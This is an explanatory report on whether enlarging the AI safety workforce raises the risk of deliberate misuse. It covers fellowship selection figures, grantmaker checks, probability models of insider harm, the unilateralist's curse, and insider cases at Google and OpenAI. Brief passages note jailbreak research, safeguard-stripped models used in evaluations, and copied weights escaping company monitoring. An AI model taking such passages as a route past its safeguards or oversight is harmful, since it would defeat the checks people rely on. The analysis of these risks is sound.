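# Does Expanding the AI Safety Workforce Create Risks of Misuse, and How Does Vetting Affect Them?

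## Who joins the AI safety workforce, how are they chosen, and what do they gain access to?

The AI safety workforce consists of people whose main job is to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It includes researchers who study how AI models behave and how to control them, evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, policy staff, and people who fund or organize this work. Over the past decade it has grown from a small circle into a profession with its own training programs, charities and government institutes. Much of that growth is deliberate, and recruiting, training and funding people to work on AI safety, known as field-building, has become a line of work in itself.

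As the AI safety workforce grows, it takes in people whom nobody in the field knew before, and some of the work involves dangerous capabilities. For example, an evaluator may have to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack by trying to use it for one. They could later use that skill, or the access that came with it, to harm people. Misuse is deliberate harm of this sort, done with access, skills, money or knowledge gained through the work, while an accident is unintended harm caused by an error, a misjudgment or a faulty setup. The distinction matters because a check on someone's character may stop misuse but will do little to prevent honest mistakes.

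Selection means choosing among applicants, usually for ability and commitment, while vetting means checking whether a person can be trusted, before or after they get access. A program can reject 95% of applicants and still do almost no vetting, and the best-documented training program in the field comes close to that.

### How many people there are

The number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* lists about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, some 600 of them technical and 500 in governance and policy, at organizations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organizations. It also attributes to 80,000 Hours a broader estimate of "several thousand people" that includes researchers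 at the big AI companies and in universities. The narrower count probably misses many of the people with the closest access to advanced models, since it undercounts safety researchers at larger companies.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field totals 1,100 people, almost all of them would be BlueDot graduates, which is hard to believe. The BlueDot figure is probably based on a broader definition of an AI safety role.

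The available estimates for 2026 cover people entering the field, not its total size. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run training programs, expect the field to train around 2,000 research fellows and around 300 fellows in other kinds of work that year. Together, that is about twice the narrow headcount for 2025. They can't all be new staff, because some people do two or three fellowships in a row and others go back to what they did before. But if even half found work in the field, the narrow headcount would roughly double.

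### The routes in, and what each one gives

A 2026 forum post, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, sorts the training programs into tiers, though its author calls the placements "somewhat vibes based". The lowest tier is open to anyone and includes weekend hackathons, reading groups and self-study. The second consists of introductory courses with a low bar for admission, like BlueDot's. The third consists of first research projects under a mentor, for instance at SPAR, a remote and mostly part-time program. The top tier consists of competitive, usually full-time fellowships, including MATS, the fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run, and policy fellowships that place people in Washington.

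The lower levels of access give people general knowledge of how developers train models, what evaluations test for, and which failures worry researchers. Nearly all of this is public. Most recruits gain only this knowledge. By BlueDot's own figures, about six in seven of the people it has reached do not hold a full-time job in the field.

Fellowships add money, computing power and contacts. According to its call for applications, MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, will pay fellows in its twelve-week winter 2027 program $6,400 a month and cover their housing, meals and travel. Those on technical projects also get up to $16,000 a month for computing. Mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But fellows usually do not get privileged access to models. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, according to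 the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing. OpenAI (2026) offers its Safety Fellows credits for its models but no access to internal systems. Outside researchers can also apply to OpenAI for free credits, which they can spend only on publicly available models and under its ordinary usage policies.

Some fellows learn skills that could be misused. Anthropic reports that some of its fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts, along with two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Another fellow worked on blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. This research is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm, and fellows keep the skills when they leave. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full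 time. For them, selection for the fellowship was in effect the first round of hiring for a more sensitive job, even though the fellowship itself gave them little that an ordinary customer lacks.

Employment at a company changes the picture. A full-time employee is an insider, a person trusted with access that outsiders lack. Some of that access is to information. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its planned safety measures with passages cut out, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and shares the uncut version with all full-time employees. The most sensitive thing a company holds is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, beyond the company's monitoring, and can train its safeguards away. (For open models this is moot, since their developers put the weights online.)

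Only some employees at an AI company can access the model weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that divided insiders by this kind of access. For one security tier, the policy promised robust controls against "basic insider risk", which came from staff without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded from that tier "sophisticated insider risk", which came from staff who had such access or could request it for a limited time.

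Independent evaluators and government institutes get a different mix of access. They may test models before release, and they sometimes need a version with the safeguards removed, because a model's refusal doesn't show what it could have done without them. The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI examine unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, would have access close to an employee's.

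Trainees can move into this kind of work quickly. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists the UK's AI Security Institute among the research groups that take in fellows. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, describes a researcher who paused his doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023, and then founded and has since run Apollo, an organization that evaluates models for deceptive behavior.

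Other roles give people access to money and political influence. The team that Asya works on funds training and recruitment, including MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. In 2025, its 11 staff gave away over $150 million, or nearly $14 million each. They can have a great deal of influence without access to a dangerous model, because their grants help decide who else enters the field and with what backing. Policy fellows gain something comparable by working near people who write laws. One round of a fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications.

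### What the training programs check

MATS has published unusually detailed figures on its selection. In summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7%. The process ran in three stages:

- A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum bar. About 90% got through.
- Language models then scored the remaining applications against rubrics. On the empirical track, much the largest, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution (machine learning, software engineering and mathematics) 35%, and soft skills 15%. After this stage 804 people were left.
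- Those people applied to particular mentors, who reviewed them, often with a work test or interview, and ranked the ones they wanted. Only 189 applicants made it onto any mentor's list.

That score does not measure whether an applicant might do harm. Depending on the mentor, applicants may also face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, according to MATS's guidance. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied to an earlier round, reports spending 22 hours on an application that involved two references, a coding test and a work test, and getting no offer. References could in principle reveal concerns about an applicant's conduct, but MATS (2026), in its review of five cohorts, analyzes them as a sign of quality. It finds that a reference from an AI safety organization is the kind most closely tied to selection.

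The closest thing to a test of motive is a question that asks applicants to rank the risks from AI. MATS scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants whose scores were in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. A randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The equivalent figure for a simple count of the kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in was 52.5%. The ranking question seems worth asking, and the MATS analysis recommends keeping it. But it measures agreement with the program's view of the risks, and a person with other purposes could learn the expected answer from public reading lists.

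Mentors mostly want people who can do the research. A commenter on *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* says that a growing number of MATS mentors care chiefly about research execution and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". Even research ability is hard to judge from an application. Across the three cohorts for which MATS gives figures, application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but had essentially no relation to how well they then did. Assessing trustworthiness accurately is a separate problem, and there is little reason to expect it to be easier.

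Other programs look for similar qualities. OpenAI puts research ability, technical judgment and execution ahead of credentials. It requires reference contacts, and its announcement mentions no other check on applicants. Anthropic also stresses the ability to carry out research and does not require a doctorate or published papers. SPAR applicants are considered separately for each project and need only one mentor to accept them, so applying to more projects improves their chances. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to between six and ten.

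How field-builders picture the danger may partly explain all this. 80,000 Hours lists several ways their work can backfire, but the list does not include recruits who mean to do harm. The risks it lists are that recruits may end up in harmful lines of work, do a bad job or alienate allies, and that a poor introduction may put capable people off. It judges these outcomes significantly rarer than the good ones.

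Personal acquaintance also serves as an informal check. In the career stories that Asya collected, people were often hired or recommended by someone who had met them at a retreat, taught alongside them or supervised them for a summer. Months of working together probably reveal more about a person than a two-page application does, but this kind of check is unlikely to keep pace with 2,300 fellows a year.

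### What grantmakers, companies and governments check

Grantmakers do look for potential harm, but mostly in the project rather than the applicant. The ARM Fund, which pays for work to reduce AI risk, warns in *Our grantmaking process* that a bad grant can cause harm as well as waste money. Its two particular concerns are work that speeds up AI progress and "safety-washing", which makes a dangerous system look safer than it is. The fund also wants to avoid people who might commit academic fraud or create a hostile environment for inquiry.

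One fund manager investigates each application and scores it from -5 to +5. Other managers may read the assessment and add their own scores, and the grant goes ahead if the average passes a threshold, which the fund says is probably between 2.5 and 3. Because the scores are averaged, a project can be approved even if one manager has spotted a serious danger. If that manager gives it -5 and four others give it +5, the average is 3, which would pass most thresholds in that range. The published procedure gives no one a veto, though in practice the other managers might listen to the objection. Approved applications then go through due diligence, which almost all of them pass. This step covers matters outside the managers' expertise, especially charity law, and ARM Fund does not describe it as a background check on the applicant.

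Much less information is available about companies' employment checks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, advice from an industry body, recommends that AI companies give each employee only the access their work requires, have several people approve sensitive actions, and run programs that detect insider threats. Those measures limit what employees can do after they are hired. The leading companies have mostly not made public how they screen people before giving them access to unreleased models or weights. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of checks would help anyone trying to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the checks are any good.

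In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help any AI company that agrees to it protect its leading models. The kinds of help it lists include "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Such a ban would be cruder than vetting because it would judge people only by nationality and leave every US citizen unexamined.

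Government bodies have the most developed form of vetting, the security clearance. Investigators look into a candidate's criminal record, finances, foreign ties and personal history before the candidate can see classified information. Some government AI jobs require a clearance, and some also require citizenship. CAISI does not appear to have said publicly which of its staff need a clearance to handle a company's unreleased model.

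## Does each additional person add to the risk?

If the AI safety workforce doubles, the chance that someone in it deliberately causes harm roughly doubles, as long as the newcomers are no more dangerous than the people already there. Suppose each of N people has an independent chance q of deliberately causing harm in a given year. The chance that all N refrain is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one case that year is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

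If N is 1,000 and q is 1 in 100,000, the formula gives a risk of about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade. This value of q is only a placeholder, because nobody has measured q for AI safety. Doubling N raises the yearly risk to about 2%, and if better vetting also halved q, the risk would fall back to about 1%. Accidents add up across people in the same way, and in biology, estimates of laboratory accidents per worker can take the place of q.

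When q is this small, the chance of at least one case in a year is very nearly N × q, so doubling the number of people raises it about as much as doubling the risk each person poses. This approximation fails if cases are common. If q were 1 in 100, a field of 1,000 people would be almost certain to have a case every year. Doubling the field would barely change that chance, but it would raise the expected number of cases from 10 to 20 a year.

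The real q for large-scale harm is probably very low. Biologists have had powerful tools for years, yet participants in the Swiss project that *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes pointed to only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001. (Smaller or undetected cases wouldn't show up in a count like that.)

An average can also hide big differences between people. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has a 10% chance of doing harm in a given year and everyone else has no chance at all. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but most cohorts of 1,000 people would add nothing to the risk, while about one in ten would include someone who adds a great deal. To halve q in this case, vetting would have to catch half of these rare people, which would be hard given the error rates of such checks.

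Newcomers may also differ from people who joined earlier. A field that pays well and leads to jobs at AI companies will attract some people who would never have joined when it was small and obscure. It's hard to say whether this raises or lowers q. Someone who joins for the salary may be less committed to safety, but may also be less likely to do something drastic for the cause.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

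The formula counts all the harm that people in the field do, including harm they would have done without joining it. The harm a recruit adds is the harm they do in the field minus the harm they would have done outside it.

Suppose someone with a grudge against an AI company has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking it in a given year, whether or not he works in AI safety. If he would succeed one time in ten as an outsider and one time in two as an insider, his yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in 1,000,000 as an outsider and 1 in 200,000 as an insider, so joining the field adds a risk of 1 in 250,000. For a course graduate who has learned only what anyone can read online, the two success rates would be nearly the same, so the added risk would be close to zero.

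Adding a person can also reduce the risk, since someone who would otherwise have sold software exploits to criminals may do less harm as a safety researcher. But joining the field can change people's motives as well as their abilities. For example, someone who becomes convinced that a company is about to build something lethal has a new reason for sabotage.

If a company has a fixed number of jobs with sensitive access, such as 20 posts that involve access to model weights, an extra applicant doesn't add an insider. A recruit adds risk only by being more dangerous than the person who would otherwise have had the job. A larger pool of applicants might even reduce the risk if the company uses it to choose more carefully. But the number of insiders does go up when a company creates new posts because more qualified people are available.

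If one person hadn't done a harmful thing, someone else might also have done it a little later. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the inventor of the machine gun hadn't come up with it, somebody else soon would have. On this view, an individual inventor mostly changes when something is invented. The commenter thinks this is no longer reassuring when an invention could decide whether humanity survives.

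The remaining risk then has to be weighed against the good that the recruit does. Suppose a recruit adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of misuse each year and works for ten years, for a total of 1 in 10,000. If each case of misuse were a catastrophe, the recruit's work would have to reduce the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000 to be worth the risk. A field of 1,000 such people would together have to reduce that chance by about ten percentage points, which is a lot to ask. If the typical case were a thousandth as bad, a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough. An estimate of q is therefore of little use without an estimate of how much damage the person could do.

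### When everyone means well

Even a field made up entirely of well-meaning people can get riskier as it grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many people can each take an action on their own, whether it happens depends on the person with the most favorable view of it, who is probably too optimistic. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

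One of their examples is the rabbit in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is the publication of how a hydrogen bomb works. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew this, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy was keeping nuclear policy out of public control.

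A similar choice could easily come up in AI safety. Suppose several researchers independently discover a way to remove the safeguards from a widely used model. Publishing it would help defenders fix the problem but also help attackers exploit it. Suppose the true value of publishing, V*, is negative, meaning that publishing would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V*. Each researcher estimates it as V* + d, where d is a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero.

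A researcher gets this wrong only if the error is large enough to outweigh the true value, that is, if d is greater than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. Then one researcher holds back with probability F(−V*). If their errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical error is about as large as the harm itself. A single researcher then publishes wrongly about 16% of the time. With four researchers, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with five it is about 58%. The table also shows the chances if better judgment halves the spread of the errors.

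| Number of people who could act | Chance that someone does, spread of errors = 1 | Chance that someone does, spread of errors = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards acting, and the estimates are right on average. The average estimate tends to get more accurate as the group grows, which is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem. But the highest estimate gets further from the truth, and in this model the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. Good ideas don't suffer in the same way, because if V* is positive and one or two people are too cautious, somebody else will go ahead.

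Better judgment helps a lot in the table. If the spread of people's errors is halved, it takes about 30 people instead of four for P to reach 50%, and if it is cut to a third, it takes about 510. But these figures depend heavily on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If a few people are prone to wild misjudgments, making everyone else a bit more careful won't help nearly as much. Bostrom and colleagues point out that P climbs towards certainty as N grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be and the action is so bad that even the largest possible error wouldn't make it look good.

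In small groups, the danger comes mostly from actions that are mildly bad. If an action's true value (V*) is −3 and the standard deviation of people's errors in judging it is 1, there is less than a 1% chance that at least one of five people will mistakenly take it. If 1,000 people could take it, the chance rises to 74%. A large enough group will include someone who misjudges even an action that nearly everyone can see is terrible.

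Screening for bad motives doesn't reduce this risk, because all these people have good motives. Selecting for judgment could help, but the training programs mostly select for research ability, and being good at running experiments may not make someone much better at predicting what will happen after publication.

### Waiting for a higher bar

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone acting for the common good who knows that others could take the same action should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

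The most obvious remedy is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasoning. If five people with the errors described above pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a wrong decision would drop from 58% to about 1%. But people who could act don't always know about each other. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, so sharing it adds to the risk. And people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

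A person can also correct for the curse on her own by requiring a higher estimated value before she acts. Her decision to act changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back. In that case she is the most optimistic member of the group, and her estimate is probably too high. Careful bidders at auctions similarly bid below what they think an item is worth, because the winner has usually overestimated it.

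Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher the bar should be when the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A person alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. In the example with V* = −1, this rule reduces the chance that at least one of four people acts from 50% to about 9%. It also means missing some good opportunities. If V* were +1, at least one of the four would act 94% of the time, compared with practically always under the lower bar.

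The rule works only if people know and follow it. If three of the four use the higher bar and the fourth, a newcomer, acts on any positive estimate, the chance of a mistake rises from about 9% to about 21%. This is a practical worry for a growing field, since new people may join faster than they can learn its habits of caution. Even experienced people would struggle to calculate the right bar. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the paper, acknowledges in a note that real people start from different beliefs, share some of their information and don't know how many others could act.

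In the remaining approach, people keep their own beliefs but let the group decide what to do. Almost any rule will help. If only the tallest of the five may act, the chance of a mistake is 16%, the same as for one person alone. If they take a majority vote, it is about 3%. People who can't hold a vote could imagine one and go along with the result they expect. Or they could defer to laws and customs that already discourage people from acting alone. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines.

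It isn't obvious who should get a vote. If only those who could take the action can vote, this leaves out people who thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. For example, a vote among researchers at the leading AI companies would exclude everyone who refused to work there because they considered the work too dangerous.

Group decisions within one organization also don't remove the unilateralist's curse between organizations. The ARM Fund averages its managers' scores, which protects it from a single overenthusiastic manager, but an applicant it rejects can try another funder. If every funder had a veto, the most pessimistic one would decide, and good projects would go unfunded too often. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse.

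### Would history have gone better with more conformity?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group, as their principle of conformity recommends, might not have led to better outcomes in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of the colleagues who could have leaked them presumably thought that doing so was wrong. The principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. The 2013 draft of the paper adds that it also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Bostrom and colleagues call such implications embarrassing.

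They offer several explanations. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters and forget the failures. Or strong pressure to conform may have kept people from acting alone, in which case the curse pushed them back towards the right amount of independence. The draft also considers whether centuries of scientific boldness might amount to a single large gamble that happened to succeed. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting an excess of conformity that still exists, removing the curse would make things worse.

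*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people still conform too much. They go along with their group, stay loyal to friends and fear for their careers. Better ways of doing things are already hard to find, and a general rule of conformity would slow progress further everywhere. The essay's examples of useful dissenters include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for handwashing, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

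The essay lists heroes but doesn't count failures, and such a list is what we would expect if people mostly remember successes. The essay also makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it argues that people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone play only a minor part. Some AI safety work, such as testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, is close to that exception, but it is less clear whether people in the field understand the dangers well enough to agree on them.

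Another commenter doubts that Galileo and Ellsberg are good examples, because the curse applies to people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. The Church and the officials running the war had different goals from the men who defied them. The commenter thinks the argument works better within effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, because shared values brought its members together. Shared values also brought together much of the AI safety workforce.

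Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch such dangers. Similarly, entrepreneurs benefit society by trying ideas that most people think are worthless, even if most of those ideas fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, areas with weak regulation and new technologies, and that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fits all three categories.

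Armstrong's reply seems the most useful of these for AI safety because it is about what happens after someone makes a mistake. A researcher who optimistically proposes a dangerous experiment does little damage if several people at her company have to approve it. But if she posts a dangerous method online, no later review can catch the mistake, and nobody can take the method back.

Caring more about catastrophe doesn't necessarily make people safer, either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. If a developer believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the lower the bar it sets for getting there first. The paper presents this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism depends on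 a rival and the developer's belief that its own system is safer, rather than on random errors among many people. Still, this is a reason not to treat concern about AI risk, which programs like MATS look for in applicants, as evidence that a person is safe.

### A few powerful people or many weak ones

Both formulas treat every person the same. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) drop that assumption in *Who Should We Fear More* and ask whether the danger of biological attacks comes mainly from many people with few resources or from a few people with a lot.

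In Sandberg and Nelson's model, an attack takes several steps, and an attacker has to succeed at each one. The chance of success at a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak attackers, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for powerful ones. There are huge numbers of weak actors and very few powerful ones, but they find that if an attack happens, the most likely culprit is still a powerful actor.

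Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing any step of an attack, that one strong actor has a 90% chance, and that all of them try. If the attack takes five steps, each weak actor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the whole group can expect 0.01 successes, compared with 0.59 for the strong actor. With three steps, the weak group can expect more successes than the strong actor, 1 compared with 0.73. With one step, the figures are 100 and 0.9. Sandberg and Nelson describe this reversal. When a technology removes steps, the number of actors starts to matter more than their power. They also find that if some steps are much harder than others, the hardest one has the most influence on who can succeed.

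Biosecurity researchers disagree about how hard the hardest step is. Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that it is testing whether a new organism will spread in the real world, which he puts at tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it, or more. Since the answer depends mostly on the environment, he thinks that no amount of computing can replace the tests, and that only well-resourced people who intend harm could cause a global biological catastrophe. (He also reports that Sandberg and Nelson saw most of the danger in the many weak actors, which is the reverse of what their abstract states.)

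*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It attributes the rarity of serious bioterrorism mainly to technical barriers, and predicts that most of the future risk will come from the large number of people who would attempt an attack if AI made the means widely available. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research organization GovAI, tries to quantify this risk. In one scenario, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The report uses past cases, expert judgment and comparable events to estimate the overall risk of attack that would result from such a change.

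For AI safety, the chain model suggests that a very capable or wealthy recruit could matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Money can buy staff and equipment for several steps at once. But the counterfactual correction also matters most for such a person, who was already powerful before joining. In the five-step example, suppose that training raises the strong actor's chance at each step from 90% to 95%. Expected successes rise from 0.59 to 0.77, an increase of 0.18. If the same training raises each weak actor's chance at each step from 10% to 20%, their overall chance rises 32-fold, and the group's expected successes rise from 0.01 to 0.32. In this example, training a thousand weak people adds more risk than training one strong person, although the strong person is still more dangerous than the whole group.

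The example assumes that everyone wants to do harm, so one would have to multiply each figure by the tiny fraction of people who do. It also leaves out access. If getting the weights is the hardest step in misusing an advanced model, a junior employee whose company gives her access to them could be a greater danger than a much richer outsider.

### Where AI safety differs from the models

Independence is the assumption that fails most clearly. People in AI safety take the same courses, read the same essays and learn from the same mentors, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This weakens the curse. If the five researchers' errors in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes would fall from 58% to about 41%. If all five always made the same error, it would be 16%, the same as for one researcher.

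Shared errors also weaken the remedies. If five people think exactly alike, their vote has a 16% chance of being wrong, compared with 3% if their errors were independent. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru. Whatever the guru believes looks like a broad consensus, even though only one person has thought about it. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that they should form their own views and then act on the combined views of many. Recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds would make the field's errors more independent, which would leave it more exposed to the curse when people act alone but better at catching mistakes when they decide together.

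People who cause harm deliberately may not act independently either. They can recruit accomplices, or come to share a grievance at work. Suppose the 1,000 people in the first example belong to groups of ten, and each group either acts together or not at all. The chance of at least one case in a year falls from 1% to 0.1%, but any case involves ten people, who may have ten different kinds of access. Rules that require several people to approve a sensitive action offer little protection if the approvers are colluding.

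The models also assume that everyone could take the same action and that its effects don't depend on who takes it, but neither is true in AI safety. A famous researcher who publishes a dangerous idea will reach more people than a student would. N should be the number of people who could take a particular action, which can be far smaller than the size of the field. It may be a few dozen for copying a company's model weights and thousands for posting a harmful idea online. Another thousand graduates of introductory courses would add many people who could post a harmful idea but almost none who could copy the weights, at least until some of them get jobs with access to them.

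## Have AI safety staff or other AI insiders deliberately caused harm?

Anyone trying to estimate how often AI insiders do harm on purpose has only a few documented cases to work from. The one that has led to a conviction involves a Google engineer who worked on data-center technology, not safety. An OpenAI engineer faces trial for allegedly recording meetings in secret. The main dispute that does involve safety staff is over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026, and OpenAI has published no details of what it says they did. (A major donor to AI safety also committed a huge fraud, but he did it with other people's money, not with access to AI.)

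### The engineer who stole from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the data centers where Google trains large AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of this information to his personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). The pages covered Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them and the software that lets thousands of them work together. In December 2023, shortly before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

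Prosecutors said that a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer several months after he began copying files. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, which proposed to build systems for training AI models. According to the prosecutors' account in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting his company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem that he was at the office.

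In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions, because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, because he thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

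The courts have established that Ding stole from his employer, but not that he did it for a government. He had worked there for about three years before he started stealing, so even a thorough check when Google hired him might have found nothing. Aviv Nahum told Mint that verifying who someone is and then trusting them can miss threats that develop over time. Ding's case fits that description, though Nahum has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells tools for detecting insider threats.

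### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used for sensitive meetings. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. The company identified Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, as the likely culprit, reported him to the FBI and fired him. He was an engineering lead, not a safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

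*הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an article on the Israeli news site Kikar, describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan on October 5 as he appeared to check behind the television. That day, security staff found a similar recorder, his wallet and his identity card in a bag he had left in another room. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

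Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. They have made several further allegations in court without charging him with anything more serious:

- Investigators found 540 recordings on one of his devices, and dozens of them captured meetings at OpenAI.
- He uploaded some recordings to the storage service Dropbox and used AI to transcribe them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).
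- He used an internal AI tool to look for information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials, and he was in contact with the Saudi communications minister.
- Before his arrest he bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12.

His lawyers dispute the impression these details give. One pointed out that Alfozan had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November 6, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). The defense has described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times story.

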